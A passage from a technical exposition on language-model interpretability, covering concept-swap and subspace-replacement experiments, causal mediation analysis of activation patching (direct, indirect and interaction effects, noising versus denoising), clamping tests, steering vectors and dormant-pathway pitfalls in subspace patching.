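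Another possible explanation for these results is that the "spider" direction contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6". Swapping the animals would then change the answer directly, without any calculation about legs. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If swapping the intermediate concepts worked only because their directions contained the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the swap of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

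The same control counts against a subtler version of the objection. A model might represent both "France" and "Paris" as general Frenchness plus a marker for "country" or "capital", without ever taking the intermediate step. Swapping either word would then change the Frenchness, and the two swaps should again work at similar depths. The result is good evidence that the model usually computes the intermediate first, but it is a median, so individual prompts could work differently.

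### One swap, sixteen questions

If an edit changes the concept itself, it should change the answer to every question about that concept. Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap of "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer to each. Merely inserting the answer "Beijing" couldn't explain the right answer about the continent.

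The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four items and four questions. Four items make twelve ordered pairs, so there were 192 trials. The correct new answer became the model's first choice in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

Swaps failed mostly when the old concept was only weakly present before the edit, as measured by the cosine between the activation and the concept's direction. Countries had the highest cosines and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small integers in some other way, or that its representation of them may not line up with the J-lens directions for number words.

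The algebra suggests a third explanation. The swap adds (c_s − c_t)(t − s), so its size depends on how much of the old concept is present. With coordinates c_s = 5 and c_t = 1, it moves the activation by 4(t − s). With coordinates of 1.5 and 1, it moves it by only 0.5(t − s), which may be too little to have any effect. Some swaps may therefore have failed because the edit was too small, rather than because the model doesn't use the concept. The improvement at double strength fits this explanation, but it also partly fits the other two. Setting the new concept's coordinate to the value it has in a prompt containing that concept would help distinguish the three explanations.

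The swap always removes one direction and adds another together, so its success rates can't show how much each step contributed. Doubling the strength doubles both the removal and the addition, so the extra 25 successes don't separate their effects either.

### Replacing a strategy

The experiment closest to exchanging one task for another has Claude choose between A and B after a happy or sad outcome. Both prompts mention repeating and switching, so the high readings for only one of them reflect the strategy the model has selected, not just the words it has read.

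When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the two strategies' directions, the model switched from repeating A to choosing B on the happy prompt, and from B to A on the sad prompt. Because there are only two possible answers, an edit that simply damaged the model or pushed it towards B might have changed the first choice, but it would be unlikely to reverse both.

This is convincing evidence that the strategy directions affect the choice. It is weaker evidence for removing one direction before adding another, because the edit did both at once and the result comes from one pair of prompts. Both directions also represent strategies, so the edit replaced one instruction with another of the same kind.

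None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of removing a task direction, or a function vector, before adding a concept direction. In their experiment with competing tasks, Opiełka and colleagues added a vector for one task and left the other in place. A direct test would use prompts that lead the model to give antonyms and compare four versions: no edit, "antonym" removed, "French" added, and both edits together. Until someone runs this test, the case for removing the task first rests on the algebra and on results from swapping one concept for another.

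### Results from models that process images

Huang and Wang (not the Huang and Wang who worked with Gong) adapted J-lens to models that take images as well as text. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and edited the representation of the country at every layer of the language model. They asked the model to name the country in one question and its capital in another.

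For the country, replacing the component in the subspace with its value from a donor run changed nearly every answer, even when the subspace contained only the directions for the two countries' names. Swapping the coordinates along the same two directions changed fewer answers.

The methods differed more clearly on the capital question. With a Canadian flag and Australia as the target, the coordinate swap changed the country answer to "Australia" but left the capital at "Ottawa". Subspace replacement with up to 25 fitted directions per country changed the capital to "Canberra". The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Across all the flags, replacement with five fitted directions per country redirected nearly every capital answer, while using about eight directions for forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

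The edit that removes the old component and injects an average target direction became less successful as the fitted sets grew. It suppressed the old capital more strongly than subspace replacement did, but the new capital also fell in the model's ranking. As in the text models, removing the old answer didn't produce the new one. The decline is probably due in part to the sizing rule, which injects less as the sets grow.

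Huang and Wang then asked seven questions about each flag, including the country's currency code and international calling code. Editing large fitted subspaces redirected most answers. For example, when they changed Ireland to Tunisia, the capital became "Tunis" and the currency "TND", but the internet domain and calling code were wrong. On questions that required an extra step, such as the code of the airport serving the capital, changing Denmark to Jamaica changed the answer from "CPH" to "SIN", Singapore's code, instead of the correct "KIN". Editing the country and the capital together worked better than editing the country alone.

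Replacing the whole activation always produced the target answer. This is a useful check that the code works, but it shows little about concepts, because the model has to give the donor run's answer if the replacement includes the last layer.

Subspace replacement has a milder version of the same problem. In the late layers, the donor run has already computed "Canberra", so a component copied from there might carry some of that answer. Huang and Wang reduced this risk by leaving words for the capitals out of the fitted sets, but the remaining directions can still overlap with those for the capitals. These results are good evidence that one name direction captures too little of a country in this model. They don't show what removal adds to addition, because all four edits remove or overwrite something, so none tests addition alone.

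### Noisy directions and untested strengths

J-lens, R-lens and the version for images all derive their directions from average effects on the model's output words, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. The R-lens version of the four-way comparison gave much the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clean-swap rate was 43.8% for replacement and 28.2% for addition alone. In Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 59.4% and 54.9%. These results rule out a quirk of ordinary gradients as the cause of the pattern, but the two lenses could still share a bias that produces it.

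As a check, Gurnee and colleagues estimated each unspoken intermediate from average activations, without using J-lens, and then split the estimate into a part made of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions for the words themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, although it held most of the estimate's variance. J-lens seems to capture most of what matters for these answers, but removing only the J-lens part may still leave something the model can use.

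Errors in a direction also affect addition and removal differently. Suppose the model represents a concept along g, and our estimate is v = 0.8g + 0.6n, where n is an unrelated direction at right angles to g. If the activation contains 10g, the reading along v is 8, and projecting out v leaves

10g − 8v = 3.6g − 4.8n

More than a third of the concept survives the removal, and the edit introduces an error along n. Adding 10v adds 8g and an error of 6n. Raising the strength of the addition can make up the shortfall, but ordinary projection removal has no strength to raise. Subtracting 12.5v would eliminate the concept but leave an error of 7.5n. Incomplete removal may be one reason the double-strength swap did better. Comparisons that use noisy directions could therefore understate what an accurate removal would achieve.

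The prompts also favour replacement, because nearly all of them have a slot, such as the animal or the country, that only one concept can fill, so the old concept competes with the new one. Removal should help less when someone steers towards a topic or tone that nothing in the prompt conflicts with.

Finally, the success rates mostly concern one short answer, while people who steer models usually care about whole passages. A better test would run addition and replacement over a range of strengths, using directions from at least two unrelated methods, and plot the rate of new answers against the damage to ordinary text. If addition alone reached the same rate with the same damage, there would be little reason to remove a direction first.

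## Causal mediation analysis: direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Removing one direction from an activation may change the effect of adding another to it, and vice versa. Similarly, in patching, the effect of a copied activation may depend on what the rest of the model is computing. Statisticians who study treatments and diseases defined effects of this kind long before researchers began patching language models.

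### Treatment, mediator and outcome

A mediation problem has a treatment, an outcome, and a mediator that the treatment changes and that affects the outcome. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl describes a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes everything that follows from taking it. The direct effect excludes the effect of the change in aspirin use, and the indirect effect is the effect of that change alone.

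To measure a direct effect, we have to hold the aspirin fixed, which we can do in two ways. A doctor could prescribe the same dose to everyone, which gives the controlled direct effect at that dose. Or each patient could take the amount they would have taken without the drug, which gives Pearl's natural direct effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose is positive.

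An indirect effect has no controlled version, because no fixed dose of aspirin can remove the drug's direct effect. To isolate the indirect effect, we have to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug.

In a patching experiment, the treatment is the change from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. The mediator is the activation at the patched site, and the outcome is usually the logit difference.

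### Four runs

Write Y(r, m) for the output of a run. The first entry gives the prompt that supplies everything except the mediator, and the second gives the prompt that supplies the mediator, with 1 for clean and 0 for counterfactual. Suppose the four possible runs give these outputs:

| | Mediator counterfactual | Mediator clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest counterfactual | Y(0,0) = 0 | Y(0,1) = 1 |
| Rest clean | Y(1,0) = 2 | Y(1,1) = 5 |

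All the effects are differences between these numbers:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 5 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 2 |
| Interaction | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) | 2 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 3 |

The clean mediator adds 1 on its own and the clean rest adds 2 on its own, but together they add 5. The interaction is the extra 2, so

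total = pure direct + pure indirect + interaction
natural indirect = pure indirect + interaction

The mediator's effect is therefore 1 in a counterfactual run and 3 in a clean run. We can split the total effect into a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 3, or into a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 1. The two splits differ only in whether the interaction counts as part of the indirect effect or the direct effect, as De Stavola (2014) notes in *Multiple Mediators*.

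In an extreme case, the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the patient recovers.

The interaction can also be negative. This happens when either of two copies is enough, because having both adds less than the sum of what each adds alone. In the earlier example of a site with a spare copy, the clean run gave 3, the counterfactual run gave −2, denoising gave 1 and noising gave 2. The pure indirect effect is therefore 3, the natural indirect effect is 1 and the interaction is −2.

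### One name for two effects

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl kept their definition but called it "natural", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Pearl's natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect, which is 1 in the example. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele kept the word "pure" for that effect and used "natural indirect effect" for the effect measured with the treatment in place, which is 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele, as does the table above. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

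Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment back to no treatment. In the example, giving only the mediator its counterfactual value in a clean run changes the output from 5 to 2, so the reverse indirect effect is −3. The natural direct effect is 2, which gives a total effect of 2 − (−3) = 5. Exchanging the labels "clean" and "counterfactual" therefore turns one indirect effect into the other with its sign reversed, while the interaction stays at 2. Readers can't tell which indirect effect a paper reports unless it states which prompt is its starting point.

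### Why a model permits runs that no human study can make

Y(0,0) and Y(1,1) are ordinary observations. The other two runs mix the treated and untreated states of the same individual, so they are very hard to obtain from people. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomly assigning a second intervention that blocks the mediator doesn't solve the problem either when the treatment and the mediator interact. Pearl's explanation is that finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment requires treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated.

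Epidemiologists usually fill the gap by assuming, among other things, that the treatment doesn't change anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. This assumption fails at almost every site in a transformer, because activations in earlier layers depend on the prompt, feed into the mediator, and also reach the output through the residual stream without passing through the mediator.

A researcher who can patch the model doesn't need this assumption. One run doesn't affect the next, so the researcher can run the same sentence with and without the intervention. The mixed run may still put the model in an unusual state, but we can observe its output directly instead of estimating it.

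### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to apply this framework to language models, to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about professions. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In their worked example, these probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

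To measure an indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave some of the model's neurons (here, single entries of the activation at that word) the values they take when "man" replaces "nurse". This is the pure indirect effect with "nurse" as the starting point, though they use Pearl's term, "natural indirect effect". They built 2,873 prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

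Vig and colleagues found that changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. But when they changed the neurons one at a time and added up the effects, the sum was 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them together. They concluded that neurons reinforce each other.

Much of the gap may come from the scale, because independent changes to a ratio multiply. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, regardless of the others. Each has a proportional effect of 0.6, so the individual effects sum to 6. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of about 109. On a logarithmic scale, which for two answers is the logit difference, the ten effects add up and there is no interaction.

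A second experiment used attention heads as mediators. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. The treatment replaced "she" with "he". In GPT-2 small, changing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

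Here the effects of single heads were nearly additive. Across the GPT-2 models, their sum differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%, and the direct and indirect effects summed to roughly the total effect. The total effect was also far smaller than for the neurons, at 0.25 in GPT-2 small. A relative change that small is close to the logarithm of the ratio (the logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22), so the heads may look more independent than the neurons partly because their total effect was smaller.

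### What noising adds to denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived what the two patching procedures estimate. Denoising compares Y(0,1) with Y(0,0), so it gives the pure indirect effect. Noising compares Y(1,1) with Y(1,0), so it gives the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Noising is the more common way to rank components, and many researchers have read its result as the effect of the component alone.

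This is why the correlation between the two rankings of attention heads varied from 0.996 to 0.15 in the earlier examples. On the gender-bias prompts, it was 0.60. On a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

### How large the interaction can be

Let z be the residual stream just after the mediator has added its output to it, in the counterfactual run, and let Ψ(z) be the outcome that the later layers compute from z. Switching to the clean prompt moves the stream by δ_M through the mediator and by δ_B through everything that bypasses it. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram, and the interaction is

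Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z) = δ_M · H̄δ_B

H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope of Ψ changes as the stream moves. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

where the curvature is the most that the Hessian can stretch a vector. The interaction is therefore small if the prompt hardly changes the mediator, hardly changes the rest, or if the later layers respond almost linearly between the four runs.

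The four-run example follows from the formula Y = m + 2r + 2mr, where m is the state of the mediator, r is the state of the rest, and both go from 0 to 1. The mixed second derivative of Y is 2, so the interaction is 2 times the change in m times the change in r. Here that is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, or 40% of the total effect. With a more similar counterfactual prompt, m and r might both start at 0.5. The interaction is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 17% of a total effect of 3. This is why noising and denoising agree when the prompts are very similar.

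Each block only adds to the stream, so the existing stream continues past it along a skip connection. Anything the new prompt changed earlier in the network can therefore bypass the mediator, and δ_B is rarely zero for a single head. It is zero if the mediator is the entire stream at every position, because nothing can then bypass it. Noising and denoising then agree exactly, but the patch replaces the whole computation and can't show which part matters. The curvature comes from the normalisation, the softmax in the attention blocks and the nonlinear MLP blocks, and few edits can avoid all of these.

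Some artificial models have little of the curvature. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights and stores each variable along directions perpendicular to those of the other variables. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 of these programs, and in 99 the interaction was practically zero for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Researchers who test a patching method only on compiled models may therefore overestimate how well it ranks the components of a trained model.

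### Backup heads

Interaction helps explain why some heads that matter receive low scores. Head L9H9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads, raising the logit difference by 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so noising it lowers the difference by only 0.294, and it ranks twelfth by noising. Four of the backup heads, which behave like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

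Ranking by denoising alone would miss most of a different group, the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help to do so. Noising puts all nine in the top 26, but denoising puts only one of them there. Their pure indirect effects are close to zero because their output is of little use unless other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name.

Neither ranking is the correct one, and the difference between them is informative. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers should also interpret interaction, not treat it as a nuisance. For a head, a negative interaction suggests that the rest of the model can work without the head, and a positive one suggests that the head depends on the rest of the model.

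But these two numbers don't identify the other heads involved. That requires joint patching, in which the researcher changes several components in the same run. For heads A and B, the noising effects satisfy

effect of both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers as a group and then measured the backup heads again. Head L10H2 became a substitute, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head L11H2's effect on the right answer went from −0.36 to +0.24. But three of the four backup heads with negative interactions had almost the same effect as before, so the name movers are not what makes them dispensable in a clean run.

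The same arithmetic applies to whole circuits. Noising the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone, because the cross-interaction was −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is noised.

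### Why patching one site at a time misses joint effects

When a researcher patches an early head A, a later head B recomputes its output from the changed stream. When the researcher patches B, A stays clean. Kadu and colleagues show that these runs can leave the joint behaviour of the two heads undetermined. For example, let a and b measure how far each head's output is from its clean value, and suppose b recomputes to half of a. Consider two possible rules for the output:

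Y = a + b
Y = a + b + 3a(b − a/2)

The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a/2, so the rules agree in every run that patches only one head. If we set a to 2 and hold b at 0, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives −4.

Single-site patching leaves more of the rule undetermined as the number of sites grows. For two sites with straight-line connections, a general cubic rule has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching leaves 3 dimensions undetermined (30.0%). For five sites, it leaves 40 of 56 (71.4%). Real connections aren't perfectly straight, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always had some sensitivity to such terms. But in 171 of those runs, the mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was over ten times larger under joint patching.

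Kadu and colleagues did the missing runs in their test on the Mary and John circuit, where a name mover's effect changed by a median of 2.62%. The earlier head in that test was one of the S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. The change in the name mover's effect is the same four-run contrast as the interaction above, with the two heads in place of the mediator and the rest.

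The 2.62% is an average over the 256 combinations tested in each run, and the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. In all eight sentence templates, a replication on 24 new prompts met both of the size limits that Kadu and colleagues had preregistered, but one limit was quite loose. More importantly, they fixed the name mover's output, which blocks the known route by which S-inhibition heads influence it. Given their values, the two outputs combine almost additively, but this doesn't make the heads independent.

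The result is also compatible with the large interaction for L9H9, because that interaction is between one head and the entire rest of the model on another prompt. The interaction here is between two heads, with everything else starting from the clean prompt.

### Additive steering measures a different quantity

In all of these effects, the mediator takes a value that the model computed on one of the two prompts. Additive steering instead measures

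Y(x, M + αv) − Y(x, M)

where x is the prompt, M is the activation the model computes on it, and αv is the added vector. No prompt need ever produce M + αv. The result is a response curve that depends on α, much as a drug trial might test doses that no patient would choose. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a related point about mean ablation: it inserts an average that no input produces, so it defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction.

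In the formula Y = m + 2r + 2mr, the two prompts set m only to 0 or 1. With r = 0, changing m from 0 to its clean value of 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the pure indirect effect is a fifth of the total effect of 5. Steering m to 5 while r stays at 0 raises the output to 5, the same as in the clean run. Steering can even work at a site that doesn't mediate the difference between the prompts. If the activation is the same for both prompts, its indirect effect is zero by definition, but the later layers may still respond to a vector added there. Successful steering therefore shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model uses that direction to tell the two prompts apart.

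Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, studied a transformer for tabular data. In one task, the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and the treatment was a change in the defendant's recorded race. They measured the total, direct and indirect effects of this change by patching layer 10, and then added a vector at the same layer to reduce the total effect.

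Steering with a vector computed from these defendants' records by changing only the race lowered the total effect slightly until α reached about 40, then raised it. At α = 75, the total effect was 0.165 higher than without steering. No one could have predicted this reversal from a single indirect effect. Across the experiments, reductions in the total effect came mostly from the direct effect. In several, the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly, even though the researchers were steering at the mediator. Strong steering may also shrink the gap between two predictions by moving both towards the same extreme, so a smaller total effect doesn't prove that the model has stopped using race.

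Some of the earlier edits fall between steering and patching. An edit that sets one reading to its value in a donor run measures an indirect effect in the strict sense, with that reading as the mediator. If the experimenter chooses the value instead, the edit measures a steering response.

### Removal and addition as four runs

The four-run arithmetic also applies when the two changes are edits. Take the earlier prompt that sets the model to give antonyms when we want a French translation. The outcome is the logit of the French word minus the logit of the antonym, and the four runs might give:

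| | "French" not added | "French" added |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" not removed | −4 | 1 |
| "Antonym" removed | −3 | 4 |

The interaction is 4 − (−3) − 1 + (−4) = 2. Removing "antonym" has an effect of 1 on its own and 3 when we also add "French". This is an interaction between two interventions, so unlike the interactions in patching, it doesn't show how the model gets from an ordinary prompt to its answer.

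A positive interaction would mean that each edit works better in the presence of the other. This is what we would expect if the old task direction stops the later layers from acting on the new one. But removal can be worthwhile without it, because the benefit of removing first is

(both − addition only) = (removal only − neither) + interaction

If the interaction were zero, removing "antonym" would still add 1. If it were −1, removing "antonym" would add nothing, perhaps because the added direction had already displaced the antonym task.

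A positive interaction could also arise because removing a large component shortens the activation, so the same added vector turns it further, whichever direction the editor removes. A researcher could check for this by removing an unrelated direction along which the activation has an equally large component. The added vector and the order of the edits must also stay the same throughout. If the strength of the addition depends on the current activation, as in the coordinate swap, the addition-only run and the combined run use different added vectors.

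Success percentages are a poor scale for this test because success has a threshold. Suppose the old answer's lead over the new one is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 3 logits and a standard deviation of 1. Removal always reduces the lead by 1 logit, addition always reduces it by a fixed amount, and the two effects add up. Success means the new answer overtakes the old one, which happens on 0.1% of prompts with no edit and on 2% with removal alone. The table gives the other rates for three strengths of addition.

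| Reduction from addition | Addition only | Both edits | Interaction in success rate | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31% | 69% | 36 points | 0 |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | 11 points | 0 |
| 5 | 98% | 100% | 0 points | 0 |

The interaction in success rates can be large, moderate or absent, even though the edits never interact in the logits. At a strength of 2.5, addition brings many prompts close to the threshold and removal takes them over it. At a strength of 5, addition alone takes nearly all prompts over the threshold, so removal can convert few more.

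Gong and colleagues found that replacement succeeded more often than addition and removal put together. This is good evidence that removal helps at the strengths they used, but such a pattern can arise without any interaction in the logits. The threshold could also explain the small gain in Llama 3.3 70B, where addition alone already succeeded most often. Averaging the logit difference over the same prompts in each of the four runs would help settle whether there is an interaction in the logits.

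## Telling activations the model uses from those that merely correlate

Saying that a model uses its "spider" direction can mean at least four things. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with a test for each and a way the test can mislead.

| Claim | Test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable from the activation | Train a probe | Later layers may ignore what the probe reads |
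| The model needs it | Remove the component and see whether the answers get worse | The edit may do damage of its own, or backup heads may make up for the loss |
| Changing it redirects the output | Interchange: set the reading to its value in a donor run | The edit may work through a path that stays idle on ordinary runs |
| The input's effect passes through it | Clamping: change something earlier but hold the reading at its old value | The effect may travel along directions that nobody clamped |

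In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how eleven models represent whether an answer is factually correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, a linear probe scored the correct one higher 80–97% of the time, depending on the model. Steering along the direction shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B, and a learned interchange located the effect in at most five dimensions. Erasing the direction reduced detection to chance, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary. But erasure methods are designed to make probes fail, so this result only shows that a probe depends on the direction. To show that the model depends on it, they would have to show that the model's own answers change after the erasure.

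### Readable in four tasks, used in two

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the clearest example of readable information that a model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings at similar rates in all four tasks. They then swapped the coordinates for "Spanish" and "French" across the tokens of the question.

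| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Across eight passages, the swap redirected nearly every answer that named the language or depended on knowing it, but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a switch. Because the same edit worked on some tasks, its failure on the others can't simply mean it was too weak. A probe alone would have missed this difference, since the language was readable every time.

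The swap covered the question but not the passage, so a model continuing the text could still have read "Spanish" from the passage's own tokens. The experiment shows only that continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" coordinate at the edited positions.

A companion experiment on line lengths did edit every position. The model saw text with a fixed line width and either continued it, reported the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties turned the reported "46" into "65" and the letter "F" into "S", but the model still broke its lines in the same place. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence about what the model uses to place them, because the swap could hardly have affected them. Number words hardly appeared in the J-lens readings while the model was continuing the text, and a coordinate swap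 does almost nothing when the coordinates are near zero.

### A direction that changes the output language

If swapping "Spanish" for "French" doesn't change the language a model writes in, some other part of the activation presumably does. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for one in seven Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite models. For each layer, Srivastav collected activations on thousands of translated sentence pairs and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The language axis d was the one of the first 150 components that best separated the two languages. The steering edit was

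h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d.

At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English towards Chinese with α = 5 produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and not just on its length.

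This still falls short of an interchange. At α = 5, the edit moves the activation five times as far as the typical gap between the languages, so it measures a steering response outside the range of ordinary text. A smaller edit, with α = 2, already turned Chinese output into English. Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because a random direction is unlikely to align with anything the later layers respond to. The axis clearly can control the output language, but these comparisons don't show how much of that control passes through it on an ordinary run.

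### Holding the coordinates fixed

Clamping tests this more directly. Gurnee and colleagues used it to follow up their test on 90 prompts with unspoken intermediates. In that earlier test, swapping the J-lens part of each estimate redirected 61% of the answers, although that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%.

In those 28% of cases, the later layers might compute the answer directly from the remainder, or they might use the remainder to rebuild the concept in J-lens form and then read it from there. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder again while clamping the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 prompts to about 5.

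This is evidence of mediation, because the two runs contain the same swap and differ only in whether the coordinates can respond to it. If the coordinates merely changed along with the answer, holding them fixed would leave the answer free to change. Holding them fixed removed most of the changes in the answer, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the coordinates. In the terms of the four runs, the swap is the treatment, the coordinates are the mediator, and the drop of 22 percentage points is a natural indirect effect.

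A natural indirect effect includes any interaction, which limits what we can conclude from the remaining 6%. The clamp holds the coordinates at their original value, so the later layers receive "spider" from the coordinates and "ant" from the remainder. Kadu and colleagues show that clamping at the original value can't reveal an interaction proportional to the product of the two changes. The remainder might have more influence if the coordinates were neutral. Repeating the test with the coordinates clamped at their average for prompts with neither animal would help check this.

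The same pattern appeared when the model had to think of an item and then name it. The J-lens part of each concept held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the coordinates were clamped. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the edits to the same size, so edit size doesn't explain the difference.

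### Steering when the answer isn't readable

Information can be readable without being used, and Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests whether a vector can also steer a model when the relevant information isn't readable. Nadaf tested function vectors for twelve tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses, in six models, with eight prompt templates per task. Vectors taken from one template and added on another usually transferred well across the 4,032 combinations. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, antonym vectors succeeded 73.8% of the time on their own template and 74.4% on the others.

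Nadaf then applied the logit lens to every layer of the unsteered model and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. With a threshold of 10% for both tests, steering worked and the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. The reverse happened in 3, all in Mistral models. Even function vectors with more than 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of words when Nadaf passed them through the lens. He concludes that they encode instructions for a computation rather than particular answers.

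That conclusion is plausible, but the lens result is weaker evidence for it than the title suggests. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so if it fails at every layer, the unsteered model hardly ever ranks the answer highly, perhaps because nothing in the prompt has led it to compute the answer. The function vector may cause the model to compute something new, in which case there was no hidden answer to read. The vectors also worked best in layers 2 to 8, long before the lens could normally find an answer. The logit lens is only one way of reading an activation, and a trained probe might have found the task. The experiment does show that nonsense from the logit lens isn't enough to rule out a direction for steering.

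### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

An interchange seems safer than steering because the new reading comes from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can still succeed through a path the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

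The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant: it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. If we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the projections onto v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. The projections differ only because h₁ differs between the runs, but the patch also changes h₂, which changes the output.

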